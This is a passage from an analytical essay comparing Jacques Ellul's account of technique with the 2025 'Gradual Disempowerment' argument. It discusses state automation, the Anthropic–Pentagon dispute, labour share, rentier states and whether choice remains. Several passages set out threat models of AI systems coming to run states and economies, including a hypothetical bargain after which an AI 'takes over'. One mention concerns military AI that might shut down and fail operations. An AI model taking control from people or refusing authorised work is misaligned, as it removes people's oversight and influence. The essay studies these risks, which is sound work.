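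A Federal Court judge approving a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The system let each official send a great many letters, but it was terrible at getting the debts right.

Australian ministers did this to find savings in the budget, which fits the second of the three pressures on states. No foreign rival forced them to. The government reversed the handover, abandoning the averaging method in 2019 after legal challenges and later repaying the money. The reversal took four years and happened because people could complain, sue and embarrass their ministers.

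Newer tools have mostly assisted officials so far. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of the assistant and found no good evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is a rare example of what happens when a company refuses the military's terms. Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the department demanded to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

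In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain under two laws. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company, and President Trump banned it across the government. Anthropic puts the cost of the designation at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

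The courts have disagreed about this. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported in mid-October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

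Under Lin's ruling, the department may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but may not punish the company in its unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Losing a customer who wants something else is an ordinary result of competition. But if Anthropic's own estimate is right, its other losses were at least ten times the value of the contract, and they came mostly from the government's use of its legal powers.

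This differs from Ellul's dilemma, in which those who refuse lose because their means are less effective. Claude did not lose this business to a better product. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment whenever they refuse the Pentagon's demands. A government with that power can remove companies that refuse without waiting for competition to do it.

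The refusal was expensive, but it did not ruin Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. It also had a limited effect on the military, which could look for another company that would accept its terms. Ellul and Kulveit and colleagues have a strong case on this point, because one supplier's refusal cannot prevent a use that another supplier will allow.

It is less clear that geopolitical rivalry caused the dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, gave weight to Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make military operations fail. That worry is as much about who controls the AI as about winning wars. Both sides wanted people to control it but disagreed about which people. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Someone who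 trusts elected governments more than companies could still side with the department.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police can check a government by refusing orders. If AI replaces many of them, a supplier's refusal to allow certain uses of its AI may be one of the few such checks left. The appeals court accepted this kind of refusal as a reasonable ground for calling the supplier a security risk.

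### Linked techniques and mutual reinforcement

A government could in principle correct an economy that had stopped serving people, and voters could correct the government. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this will be enough. The first is that the connections between societal systems can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking.

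Their second reason is that correcting the problem in one domain may only move it to another. If the state supports people who have lost their work to AI, they come to depend on it. If the state protects them from harmful AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state would help with both, but any effect AI has had on voters' opinions would then influence the state more. The third reason is that the same incentives to use AI are present in every domain, so a domain that is supposed to correct another is probably changing too.

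Ellul's corresponding idea is the necessary linking of techniques, which he illustrated with cotton. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they needed more yarn than spinners could make by hand. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, which created a need for the power loom. Factories then needed transport, credit and housing for their workers. Elwell's chapter *Technique and the State* extends this sequence to the state, beginning with the political techniques that governments need to administer and coordinate the economy.

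Ellul's account and the 2025 argument for gradual disempowerment both explain how a change in one field leads to changes in others without anybody planning the whole. In Ellul's account, a new method in one field creates a need for new methods in others. Once a bank can approve a loan in a second, it wants the applicant's tax records just as quickly, which gives the tax office a reason to automate. In the 2025 account, a change in one field gives an organisation power it can use in another. A company that has grown rich from AI can pay for lobbyists whether or not anyone needs a new law. The bank's demand on the tax office ends when the records arrive quickly enough, but a company that obtains a favourable law has more money to spend on lobbying for the next one.

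Losses that reinforce each other can still level off before people lose all influence. As with Ellul's chains of problems, the outcome depends on whether each round is smaller or larger than the last. Suppose people lose one unit of influence over the economy, and each unit lost in either the economy or the state causes a loss of half a unit in the other. The losses then total about 1.33 units in the economy and 0.67 in the state. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that losses in one domain cause losses in another, but none to think that the effect is strong enough to make each round larger than the last.

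Some connections also work in the opposite direction, as tobacco shows. Medical research changed what people believed about smoking, and voters then accepted taxes and bans that the industry had long resisted. The share of American adults who smoke fell from more than 40% in the mid-1960s to just over 10% in the early 2020s. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the researchers, jurors and voters who brought this about had influence partly because the economy and the state still needed them.

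## Whether people must be needed in order to keep influence

Ellul differs most from Kulveit and colleagues on what people gain from being needed. Their 2025 paper treats being needed as people's main protection, which AI may remove. Ellul also thought that technical society needs people, but he thought they had lost control of it anyway.

### The argument from need

In steps, the argument of the 2025 paper is:

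1. Economies, states and cultures have depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
2. This gave employers and rulers a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, and it let people bargain by threatening to stop.
3. Much of what people get from these systems comes from this dependence, perhaps more than from voting or boycotts.
4. If AI does the work instead, employers and rulers have less reason to look after people, and the systems might stop serving them.

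According to Kulveit and colleagues, earlier machines did not have this effect because each took over a narrow task and left people to move on to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to work out which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do that too.

The argument's conclusion is only that the systems might stop serving people. For example, a mining company might run a clinic for its workers' families because miners are more reliable when their families are healthy. After the company automates the mine, it may keep the clinic open out of decency or to avoid bad publicity. But it would no longer lose workers by closing the clinic, and it would save money.

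Kulveit and colleagues also apply the argument to dictatorships, pointing out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. They argue that South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law while still autocracies, and that this helped turn them into democracies after two generations.

*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still depending on people. It argues that this dependence set a limit, because systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. But the limit can be very loose. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge depended almost entirely on human labour, yet around a fifth of its people died between 1975 and 1979. The regime fell within four years, but it fell because Vietnam invaded.

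Step 2 combines two kinds of protection. A farmer feeds an ox because he needs it to plough, but the ox can't bargain for better hay by refusing to plough. Being needed may be enough to keep people fed, but to have influence they must also be able to withhold what the other side needs.

### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues call labour's share of American GDP "remarkably stable" at around 60%, but more recent figures look less stable. Workers received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* compares this with 63.9% in early 2000 and reports that the records go back to 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab puts the share at 65% in the early 1950s.

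These figures cover businesses outside farming, while the paper's 60% covers the whole economy, so they do not directly contradict it. But a broader measure has also fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits make up less than half of national income. This measure excludes self-employed people's earnings.

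AI probably explains little of the fall in workers' share of US income so far. Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) attributes the recent gap between output and pay mostly to a decade of automation, capital spending, and slower hiring by firms that had overhired after the pandemic.

The trend is also a poor guide to the future. The share fell by 11.1 percentage points between early 2000 and mid-2026, and at that rate it would reach zero in about 125 years. If it kept falling as fast as it did in the second quarter of 2026, when it lost 0.9 points, it would get there in about 15.

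A more basic problem is that the labour share measures what workers are paid, not how much they are needed. Suppose a bakery sells £1 million of bread a year and pays its ten bakers £600,000 in total. If better ovens raise sales to £1.2 million and the bakers' pay stays the same, their share falls from 60% to 50%. The bakery still needs all ten, and a strike would now cost it more.

Rising wages would not show that people will continue to be needed, either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything.

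The paper's other figure, consumer spending at about 70% of GDP, is also less stable than it seems. It was nearer 60% in the 1960s and rose over decades when labour's share fell. Households can spend pensions, dividends and government benefits as well as wages, so people can remain important as customers while wages matter less, provided they keep receiving income from these other sources.

### Taxes, armies and oil

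Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly for the link between being needed and having political rights. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that European rulers built their states largely by preparing for war. They needed money and soldiers, so they had to bargain with the people who could supply them. In return, their subjects gained rights and a say in government.

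Rentier states are a test of this idea because they get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by AI profits to become similarly unresponsive to their citizens.

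Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was very unlike Denmark even before oil was found in Saudi Arabia. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic.

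Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the oil money. Once many governments had taken over the industry, oil made a change to democracy less likely. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the money reaches the government, and the same might be true of AI profits.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may more easily prevent a democracy from developing than destroy an existing one, which would be reassuring for today's democracies. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them to work, so it has never been in the position Kulveit and colleagues describe.

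The Gulf states are a harder case for the argument from need. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. The governments need these workers badly but can deport them, and the workers have almost no political influence. Citizens do much less of the work yet receive secure government jobs and generous benefits. If rulers mainly served the people they needed, we would expect the foreign workers to live better than the citizens.

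The citizens' disempowerment looks more relative than absolute, since they live comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out. The rentier comparison gives some reason to fear that people will lose their say over government, but much less to fear that they will starve.

### Ellul's interchangeable people

The position of the Gulf's foreign workers would probably not have surprised Ellul. He thought that technique always needs people but that anyone with the training can do the work, so in his view people could be necessary and still have no control.

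Ellul also thought that organisations adapt people to technique. In his introduction to Ellul and Lewis (2024), *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques," The Technological Society (1954)*, Ted Lewis explains that for Ellul, technique is also adapted to people. A supermarket might redesign its tills to spare the cashiers' wrists, and also train the cashiers to scan twenty items a minute. Both changes speed up the queue. The cashiers may be more comfortable, but they have no more say over how fast they work. When a mass society runs without any friction, it reaches what Ellul called "total integration".

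Kulveit and colleagues write that people in an AI-run economy might become like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. This comparison fits Ellul's view better than their own, because the cattle have no influence even though the farm depends on them.

Ellul expected technique to draw idle people into work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to push workers out of it. In a passage that Heystee quotes, Ellul argued that an economy that demands ever more production cannot accept people who produce nothing, so the police have to find ways to put these "useless consumers" to work. If machines produced more without human help, this pressure would disappear, and Ellul's theory gives little idea of what would happen to people then.

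Heystee's claim that people have already lost control depends on defining technology as out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. Heystee thinks society fits this definition because it pursues efficiency instead of human ends, and schools train accountants, physicians and bureaucrats to help. Heystee avoids the word "rogue" because most people contribute willingly, and those who choose an inefficient life end up on the margins and pose no threat.

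According to Heystee, writers on AI risk make three mistakes. They look for a particular machine that might escape, they assume that people can still steer technology, and they place the danger in the future. The first criticism doesn't apply to Kulveit and colleagues, who write about whole economies and states. The second applies only in part, since they doubt that changing course will be easy. The third applies fully, because they think societal systems still serve people fairly well.

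Heystee treats people who like technical society as assimilated and people who reject it as marginal. This makes the argument hard to test, because neither approval nor opposition could count against it. Heystee also accepts Ellul's claim that nuclear research had to produce the bomb before it could produce industrial power. But the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded. The bomb came before power stations largely because a government at war wanted one, so human purposes helped set the order.

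Even so, Heystee identifies a real weakness in the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues judge a system by whether it produces what people want, but admit in a footnote that culture largely determines what people want. If a town closes its local shops and cancels its buses, nearly everyone there will want a car. When they buy cars, the economy gives them what they want, so it is well aligned by the paper's definition. The more of our wants arise in this way, the more the paper overstates how well things are going now. Kulveit and colleagues answer that we can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare. This is reasonable, but welfare is a different standard from the one in their definition.

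But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, Ellul was wrong to consider people defeated while technique still depended on them. A supermarket that can replace any one cashier within a week still cannot replace all of them on a Saturday morning. Workers who have no power individually may have considerable power together, and interchangeable workers may even find it easier to unite, because they want much the same things.

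### What would tell the two views apart

If the argument from need is correct, people should gain when they can withhold something important and lose when others can manage without it, even if their jobs and training stay the same. If Ellul is correct, policy should follow efficiency in both cases, and workers should get only what makes them more productive.

Two strikes by British coal miners came close to such a test. In early 1974 most of Britain's electricity came from coal, and the government had put much of industry on a three-day week to save power. When the miners voted to strike, the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost office. The next government gave the miners a large pay rise. Before the strike of 1984–85, Margaret Thatcher's government built up large stocks of coal, and during the strike power stations burned more oil. After a year the miners went back to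 work without an agreement.

The miners' work had changed little in ten years, but the country could now go much longer without it. This fits the argument from need, but the second strike also differed in other ways. Many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and new laws restricted picketing.

Ellul lived through a similar test in 1936, when he was 24. Roughly two million French workers went on strike, many of them occupying their factories, and within weeks they had won pay rises, two weeks of paid holiday and a 40-hour week. Employers had not offered these gains to improve efficiency. In late 1938, however, the government relaxed the 40-hour limit, partly to speed up rearmament against Germany, and a general strike in protest failed. So the workers changed policy, and the paid holidays survived, but military rivalry helped undo a part that held down production, much as Ellul would have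 expected.

War has also increased people's bargaining power. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, 2010) found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War went on to tax their richest citizens much more heavily than countries that did not. When ordinary people had to risk their lives, it was harder to argue against taxing the rich more. A government that fights with drones needs fewer soldiers and may face less of this pressure.

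Being needed is not enough by itself to keep influence, though. The Black Death killed at least a third of England's people in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. Parliament tried to hold wages down, but they rose anyway, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords tightened serfdom over the following centuries and stopped peasants from leaving because they needed their labour.

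| Group | Did others need their work? | Could they withhold it? | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British miners, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Great |
| British miners, 1984–85 | Less urgently | Yes | Small |
| Eastern European serfs | Yes | Rarely | Small |
| Foreign workers in the Gulf | Yes | Rarely | Very small |
| British pensioners today | Hardly | They have little to withhold | Great |

For the first four groups, influence requires both conditions. Ellul was right that people can be needed and still have no power, but the miners were needed in 1974, and they brought down a government.

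Pensioners are the exception. Few do paid work and none are conscripts, but the British government raises the state pension every year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and their votes seem to protect them without anyone needing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and who keep the courts and elections running. No country has yet tried to protect its whole population this way.

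### Would people still own everything?

Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but points out that somebody will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to owners, who are people. If they do, competition between copies may push wages down to the cost of running the copies, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

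The outcome depends on how much each side saves. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, AI systems own 1%, and capital earns 10% a year. If people spend half of their return and AI systems reinvest all of theirs, people's capital grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' by 10%. AI systems would then own half of all capital after about 99 years. A 50% tax on the AI systems' return would cut their growth to 5% and keep their share at 1%. So Davidson's tax would work in this case, if governments kept collecting it for a century.

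But ownership protects only people who own something. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of household wealth. If wages disappeared and nothing else changed, they would have almost no income. Davidson agrees that power could become extremely concentrated, but he sees this as a different danger from all of humanity losing influence.

Kulveit replied under the post that both property and taxation depend on the state, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson answered that property already depends on it completely. Somebody writing on Kulveit's behalf replied that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This seems right, since people can live on wages if the state fails to protect their property, and AI could take those wages away.

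Kulveit also doubted that income in people's names would stay under their control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government raises or spends it. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their powers gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which is more like a violent takeover by AI than a gradual one. English landowners may be a better example. They owned most of the land when the Industrial Revolution began, and many stayed rich, but much of the new wealth and influence went to other people.

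Davidson made a similar objection about culture. He argued that even if AI produces most songs and stories, people with money will decide which ones succeed, and people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, so others will avoid copying them. Kulveit thought this gave too much weight to money, because culture shapes what customers want in the first place. He pointed to anonymous accounts that influence right-wing political discussion in America and are run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power. Another commenter was more hopeful. If AI can make content about as engaging as people can bear, groups that favour human interests might fund only 1% of it and still compete with the rest.

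Davidson also found it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems told them the truth, since they would be few and have every reason to cooperate. Kulveit replied that the person in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. If a government's AI systems serve the institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which both citizens and officials would resist.

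Davidson asked why leaders who saw this coming would not simply change the AI systems' goals. One of the paper's co-authors suggested that some would knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI takes over. Rivals might then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson still guessed that if AI reliably did what its developers intended, everyone would be about ten times less likely to be disempowered than a few people would be to gain extreme power.

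The argument from need seems stronger for ordinary people than for their leaders. A president who controls an automated army has power whether or not anyone needs the president's work. But a nurse whose hospital no longer needs nurses has lost the ability to strike, and it matters little whether a billionaire owns the hospital or an AI runs it.

### Control that majorities do not have

Some critics doubt that people have much control left to lose. Most citizens of a democracy, acting together, could not reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company. Even a very large majority could not do it quickly. Companies already break laws, and a few people already hold a great deal of power, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

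Some evidence for this view comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with opinion surveys. It found that the average citizen's opinion had almost no separate effect on what the government did, after accounting for what rich people and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed.

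A majority that is slowed or blocked may still have power. Voters who cared enough about the data centre could elect a legislature that changed the law. Protections that earlier citizens chose are part of what slows them, and many of these voters would want the same protections if the government tried to close their own businesses.

Kulveit and colleagues also need to show only that ordinary people now have some influence that AI could take away, not that they rule. A rich minority that gets its way in parliament still needs other people to run its hospitals and power stations, and those people can refuse to work. The more unequal power is now, the more the ability to refuse may matter to those workers.

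## What it means to say that no one chose

Ellul and Kulveit and colleagues both describe people ending up in a society that none of them chose. This can mean at least four things:

1. Nobody intended the overall result.
2. Each person chose, but every alternative was costly.
3. People chose, but their training or surroundings had already shaped what they wanted.
4. There was no choice at all.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. Someone who moves to a distant suburb doesn't intend to lengthen the morning traffic jam, but that doesn't show they had no choice about moving.

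### One hospital, four claims

Suppose the director of a city hospital buys an AI triage system, which decides how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor. She buys it because three rival hospitals have one and patients have started going there. Ten years later every hospital in the city uses such a system, and hardly any nurse can do triage without it.

The directors wanted shorter queues, and none of them set out to make the city dependent on software. But if the supplier sold the system below cost and planned to raise the price once nurses had lost the skill, then it did intend that dependence.

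The director could also have refused. If refusing would have cost the hospital 1% of its income, she could probably have saved the money elsewhere. If it would have cost 20%, she might have had to close the emergency department. She may say "I had no choice" in either case, but at 1% she would be exaggerating.

The hospital manager might have bought the system even without rivals, because her management course and her board both judged hospitals by waiting times. A health ministry could test this by compensating every hospital that refuses the system for exactly what it loses by refusing. If she then refuses, her reason for buying was to avoid that loss, and if she still buys, she wants the system.

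That wouldn't make her choice less real, since every want has a source. Medical school teaches surgeons to want clean hands, and we still think they choose to wash them. A more useful test seems to be whether she would change her mind if she learned that the system often misses heart attacks in young women. If she would, her training influenced her decision but didn't determine it.

The hospital case is hard to fit to the claim that there was no choice at all. Even if the company that runs the hospital's records switched on AI triage in an overnight update, and the director had no say and could not switch it off, somebody at the company would still have chosen to do it.

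The four claims also suggest different remedies.

| If this is true | This might change the result |
|---|---|
| Nobody intended the result | Showing directors where their separate purchases are leading |
| Refusing was too costly | Requiring every hospital to keep trained triage nurses |
| Training had shaped the director's wants | Judging hospitals by patients' health as well as waiting times |
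| There was no choice | Nothing the director could do |

### What Ellul claimed

Ellul made all four claims at different points in *The Technological Society*. On page 80 he denied choice outright, writing that someone comparing methods "does not make a choice of complex and, in some way, human motives" and can decide only for the most efficient. On page 84, however, he wrote that people can keep to non-technical means, but that rivals then defeat them. Someone who can refuse and lose still has a choice, though perhaps a miserable one. Ellul moved from "those who refuse will lose" to "nobody can refuse", but his point about defeat supports only the first claim.

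The claim that people's wants are shaped appears on pages 134–140, which describe organisations adjusting workers to the technical operations that still require them, and again in the chapter on human techniques. Heystee adds that people are mostly satisfied with technical decisions because these win wars and save energy. But if people are satisfied, what they would lose by refusing isn't why they comply. A director may comply contentedly because their wants have been shaped, or reluctantly because the alternatives would be worse for them. Ellul did not try to work out which is more common.

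On pages 90–92, Ellul called human intervention only an "incidental cause" of the way one discovery follows another. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner quotes a similar passage, in which Ellul describes the growth of technique as "not calculated, desired, or chosen". Those are three separate claims. Nobody calculates or desires a national birth rate of 1.4 children per woman, but it results largely from what couples choose.

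Ellul was more careful in his foreword to the American edition (starting on p. xxvii). He wrote that he did not deny individual action but thought it could not be discerned "at the most general level of analysis". Winner traces this approach to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who treated a country's suicide rate as a fact about the society and looked for its causes in other such facts. The approach is reasonable. An insurer can predict roughly how many of its 100,000 customers will leave next year without knowing why any of them will. But the insurer cannot conclude from this that its customers have no choice, and Ellul draws that kind of conclusion about the individual on page 80.

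He also told his American readers that his forecast would hold only "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". If people can still do this, they have a choice they are failing to use. On the most charitable reading, Ellul believed the three weaker claims and stated the strongest one for emphasis. This reading makes his argument more plausible but leaves room for the remedies in the table.

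### Writing as if technique acted

Ellul's style makes the slide easier to miss. He wrote that technique "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitations" (p. 134). Heystee, who doesn't think Ellul meant such sentences literally, tried to restate his account in terms of what people do, but found this was not always possible, especially for the autonomy of technique. Trying to restate a few of Ellul's phrases this way suggests why.

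| Ellul's wording | With people as the subject | What we can now ask |
|---|---|---|
| Technique "engenders itself" | Engineers use existing methods to invent new ones | Who pays the engineers? |
| Technique "elicits and conditions" social change (page 133) | When some people adopt new methods, others have to change how they live | Who adopts them, and who has to change? |
| Technique "tolerates no judgment from without" (page 134) | Engineers and managers ignore moral objections | Do they always? |

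The sentence about engineers loses little meaning when people become its subject. Winner restates self-augmentation in much the same way, as the continuing work of thousands of people in science and engineering. But the sentence about moral objections becomes a generalisation with obvious exceptions. Research ethics committees, for example, turn down medical trials that would produce results faster, and they are easy to overlook when technique is the subject.

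Heystee restates automatism and adds that work isn't technical to the extent that the person doing it makes a meaningful choice. But this makes the absence of choice in technical work true by definition, and leaves open how much of a hospital's work is technical in this sense.

Replacing a statement about technique with a list of what individuals did can hide a pattern. A traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and someone reading an accurate list of what each driver did might never notice the jam. "Technique spreads" is useful shorthand for a similar pattern, one that no single engineer would see. Verbs such as "tolerate" are a problem because they suggest a will and discourage the reader from asking whose it is. Vivid language doesn't have to do this. Marx, as Winner recounts, called the factory a "mechanical monster" and was still clear that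 capitalists owned it.

Winner found a similar habit among writers on modernisation, who described it both as an unstoppable process and as a matter of free decisions. The economist Clark Kerr wrote that arguing against industrialisation was now "futile". The political scientist David Apter described modernisation as a process within which governments must act, but he also thought that being modern meant seeing life as a set of choices. Winner blamed part of the confusion on English grammar, because the verb "modernise" needs somebody to do it, while the noun "modernisation" sounds like something that happens by itself.

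Much of what Winner called a paradox disappears once we separate the four claims. Each hospital director can freely choose a triage system, and the city can still end up with a dependence that nobody wanted. Talk of free choice conflicts with talk of an unstoppable process only if that process is supposed to leave the directors no choice.

Kulveit and colleagues sometimes write like Ellul. On page 13 they imagine states becoming "self-serving entities" that pursue their own survival. We can rewrite this with officials as the subject, as long as officials run the state. If AI systems run most of it, they may be making the decisions, and then a sentence with only human subjects would be wrong. People always made the decisions in Ellul's bureaucracies, so his way of writing may suit an automated ministry better than it suited anything in 1954.

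### What the 2025 argument needs

The argument for gradual disempowerment needs only two of the four claims: that nobody has to intend the overall result, and that those who refuse are put at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process requires no deliberate scheme or grab for power by AI (p. 14). They attribute it to people and institutions "following their local incentives" (p. 18), meaning doing what benefits each of them in their own position. They also cite Dafoe's view that everyone may be free locally to make uncompetitive choices for a time (p. 17).

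*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses wants that are shaped from outside in a footnote on page 6, but its argument does not depend on them. A director who had formed all her wants by herself would still lose patients by refusing. The paper also could not consistently claim that people have no choice, because it says on page 19 that they can still intervene. It warns that they could have fewer choices later, for instance about whether to use AI in cultural life. It treats the loss of choice as something to prevent, whereas Ellul writes on page 80 of his book that it has already happened.

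Kulveit has since applied the idea of local incentives to AI researchers, many of whom he found strangely reluctant to discuss gradual disempowerment. The leading AI companies grew out of worries about technical dangers, and their plans mostly address those. A researcher who concludes that well-behaved AI could still leave people powerless has found a problem their employer has no plan for. Kulveit's example is the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes in some detail how AI might cure diseases but is vague about how an economy would work once it no longer needed human labour.

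Kulveit did not accuse individual researchers of choosing badly. One reader who works on technical safety recognised the impulse to dismiss the problem, because they had many ideas about the technical work and none about gradual disempowerment. Researchers may at first avoid the question because working on it brings little reward, then after a few years lose the desire to pursue it because it no longer seems important.

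But incentives can explain why people ignore an argument without showing that the argument is right. Some researchers may expect a sudden loss of control to come first, which would make it sensible for them to work on that. Kulveit has incentives too, since he helped write the paper he wants people to discuss.

### People who choose and gain

A common objection to calling a development inevitable is that doing so hides the people who make the decisions and profit from them. Winner describes a school of thought that finds industrialists behind industrialisation and modernisers behind modernisation. The claim that nobody intended to weaken human influence may be true and still mislead in the same way, because people can profit from a decision that risks harm without intending the harm, as a landlord does when he saves money on fire doors.

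Kulveit and colleagues give examples of people who deliberately push for particular changes. AI companies have reason to oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and some people are trying, in their own interest, to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI. Suppose a lobbyist persuades a legislature to drop a rule requiring human oversight of medical AI. The lobbyist intends that result and knows which client is paying for it. If twenty such changes leave patients with nobody to appeal to, no one may have planned the combined result, but we could still name the people behind each change.

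Some people even argue for the overall change. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that innovators only seem to choose between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. They think AI that replaces workers will come anyway because it is so much more useful. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

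Much of the evidence that Barnett and colleagues give resembles Ellul's. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. British and German engineers ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Spanish and the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop as it runs down into a valley. They also quote Robert Merton, who wrote the introduction to the English edition of Ellul's book.

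Like Ellul's examples, this is better evidence about inventors than about what people do with inventions. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Two countries with the same AI could likewise leave different decisions to people. One might let it rank emergency patients, and the other might use it only to check a nurse's ranking. Barnett and colleagues would answer that the country that automates fully will grow faster, which is an argument about competition, not invention.

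They also accept that people can influence timing, which matters more than they suggest. Suppose careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread. A quarter of today's workers will have retired after 10 years, and three quarters after 30. If full automation takes 30 years instead of 10, far fewer people will lose a job in mid-career. Barnett and colleagues think timing matters too, since they want to bring forward medical cures that could extend billions of lives.

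The essay ends with a recruitment notice: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" In 1977, Winner had noticed something similar in the political scientist Myron Weiner, who treated modernisation as a set of changes sweeping the world and then asked how social scientists could hasten it. People can hasten something that would happen anyway, so this isn't strictly a contradiction. But the more difference the recruits make, the less inevitable the change is.

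Barnett and colleagues signed the essay and openly defend full automation as desirable as well as inevitable. They intend an economy without human workers, but they expect people to benefit from it, so they do not intend human disempowerment.

Their critics treat them as people who made a choice. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced a move to Mechanize from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit Besiroglu had co-founded, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US responded, "You are a traitor". Calling someone a traitor assumes that they could have done otherwise. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025), a co-founder of Workshop Labs, likens the essay to Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago argues that people can steer technology by developing some kinds before others. For instance, a health ministry could pay for tools that help nurses with triage before it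 pays for systems that replace nurses.

### Would somebody else have done it?

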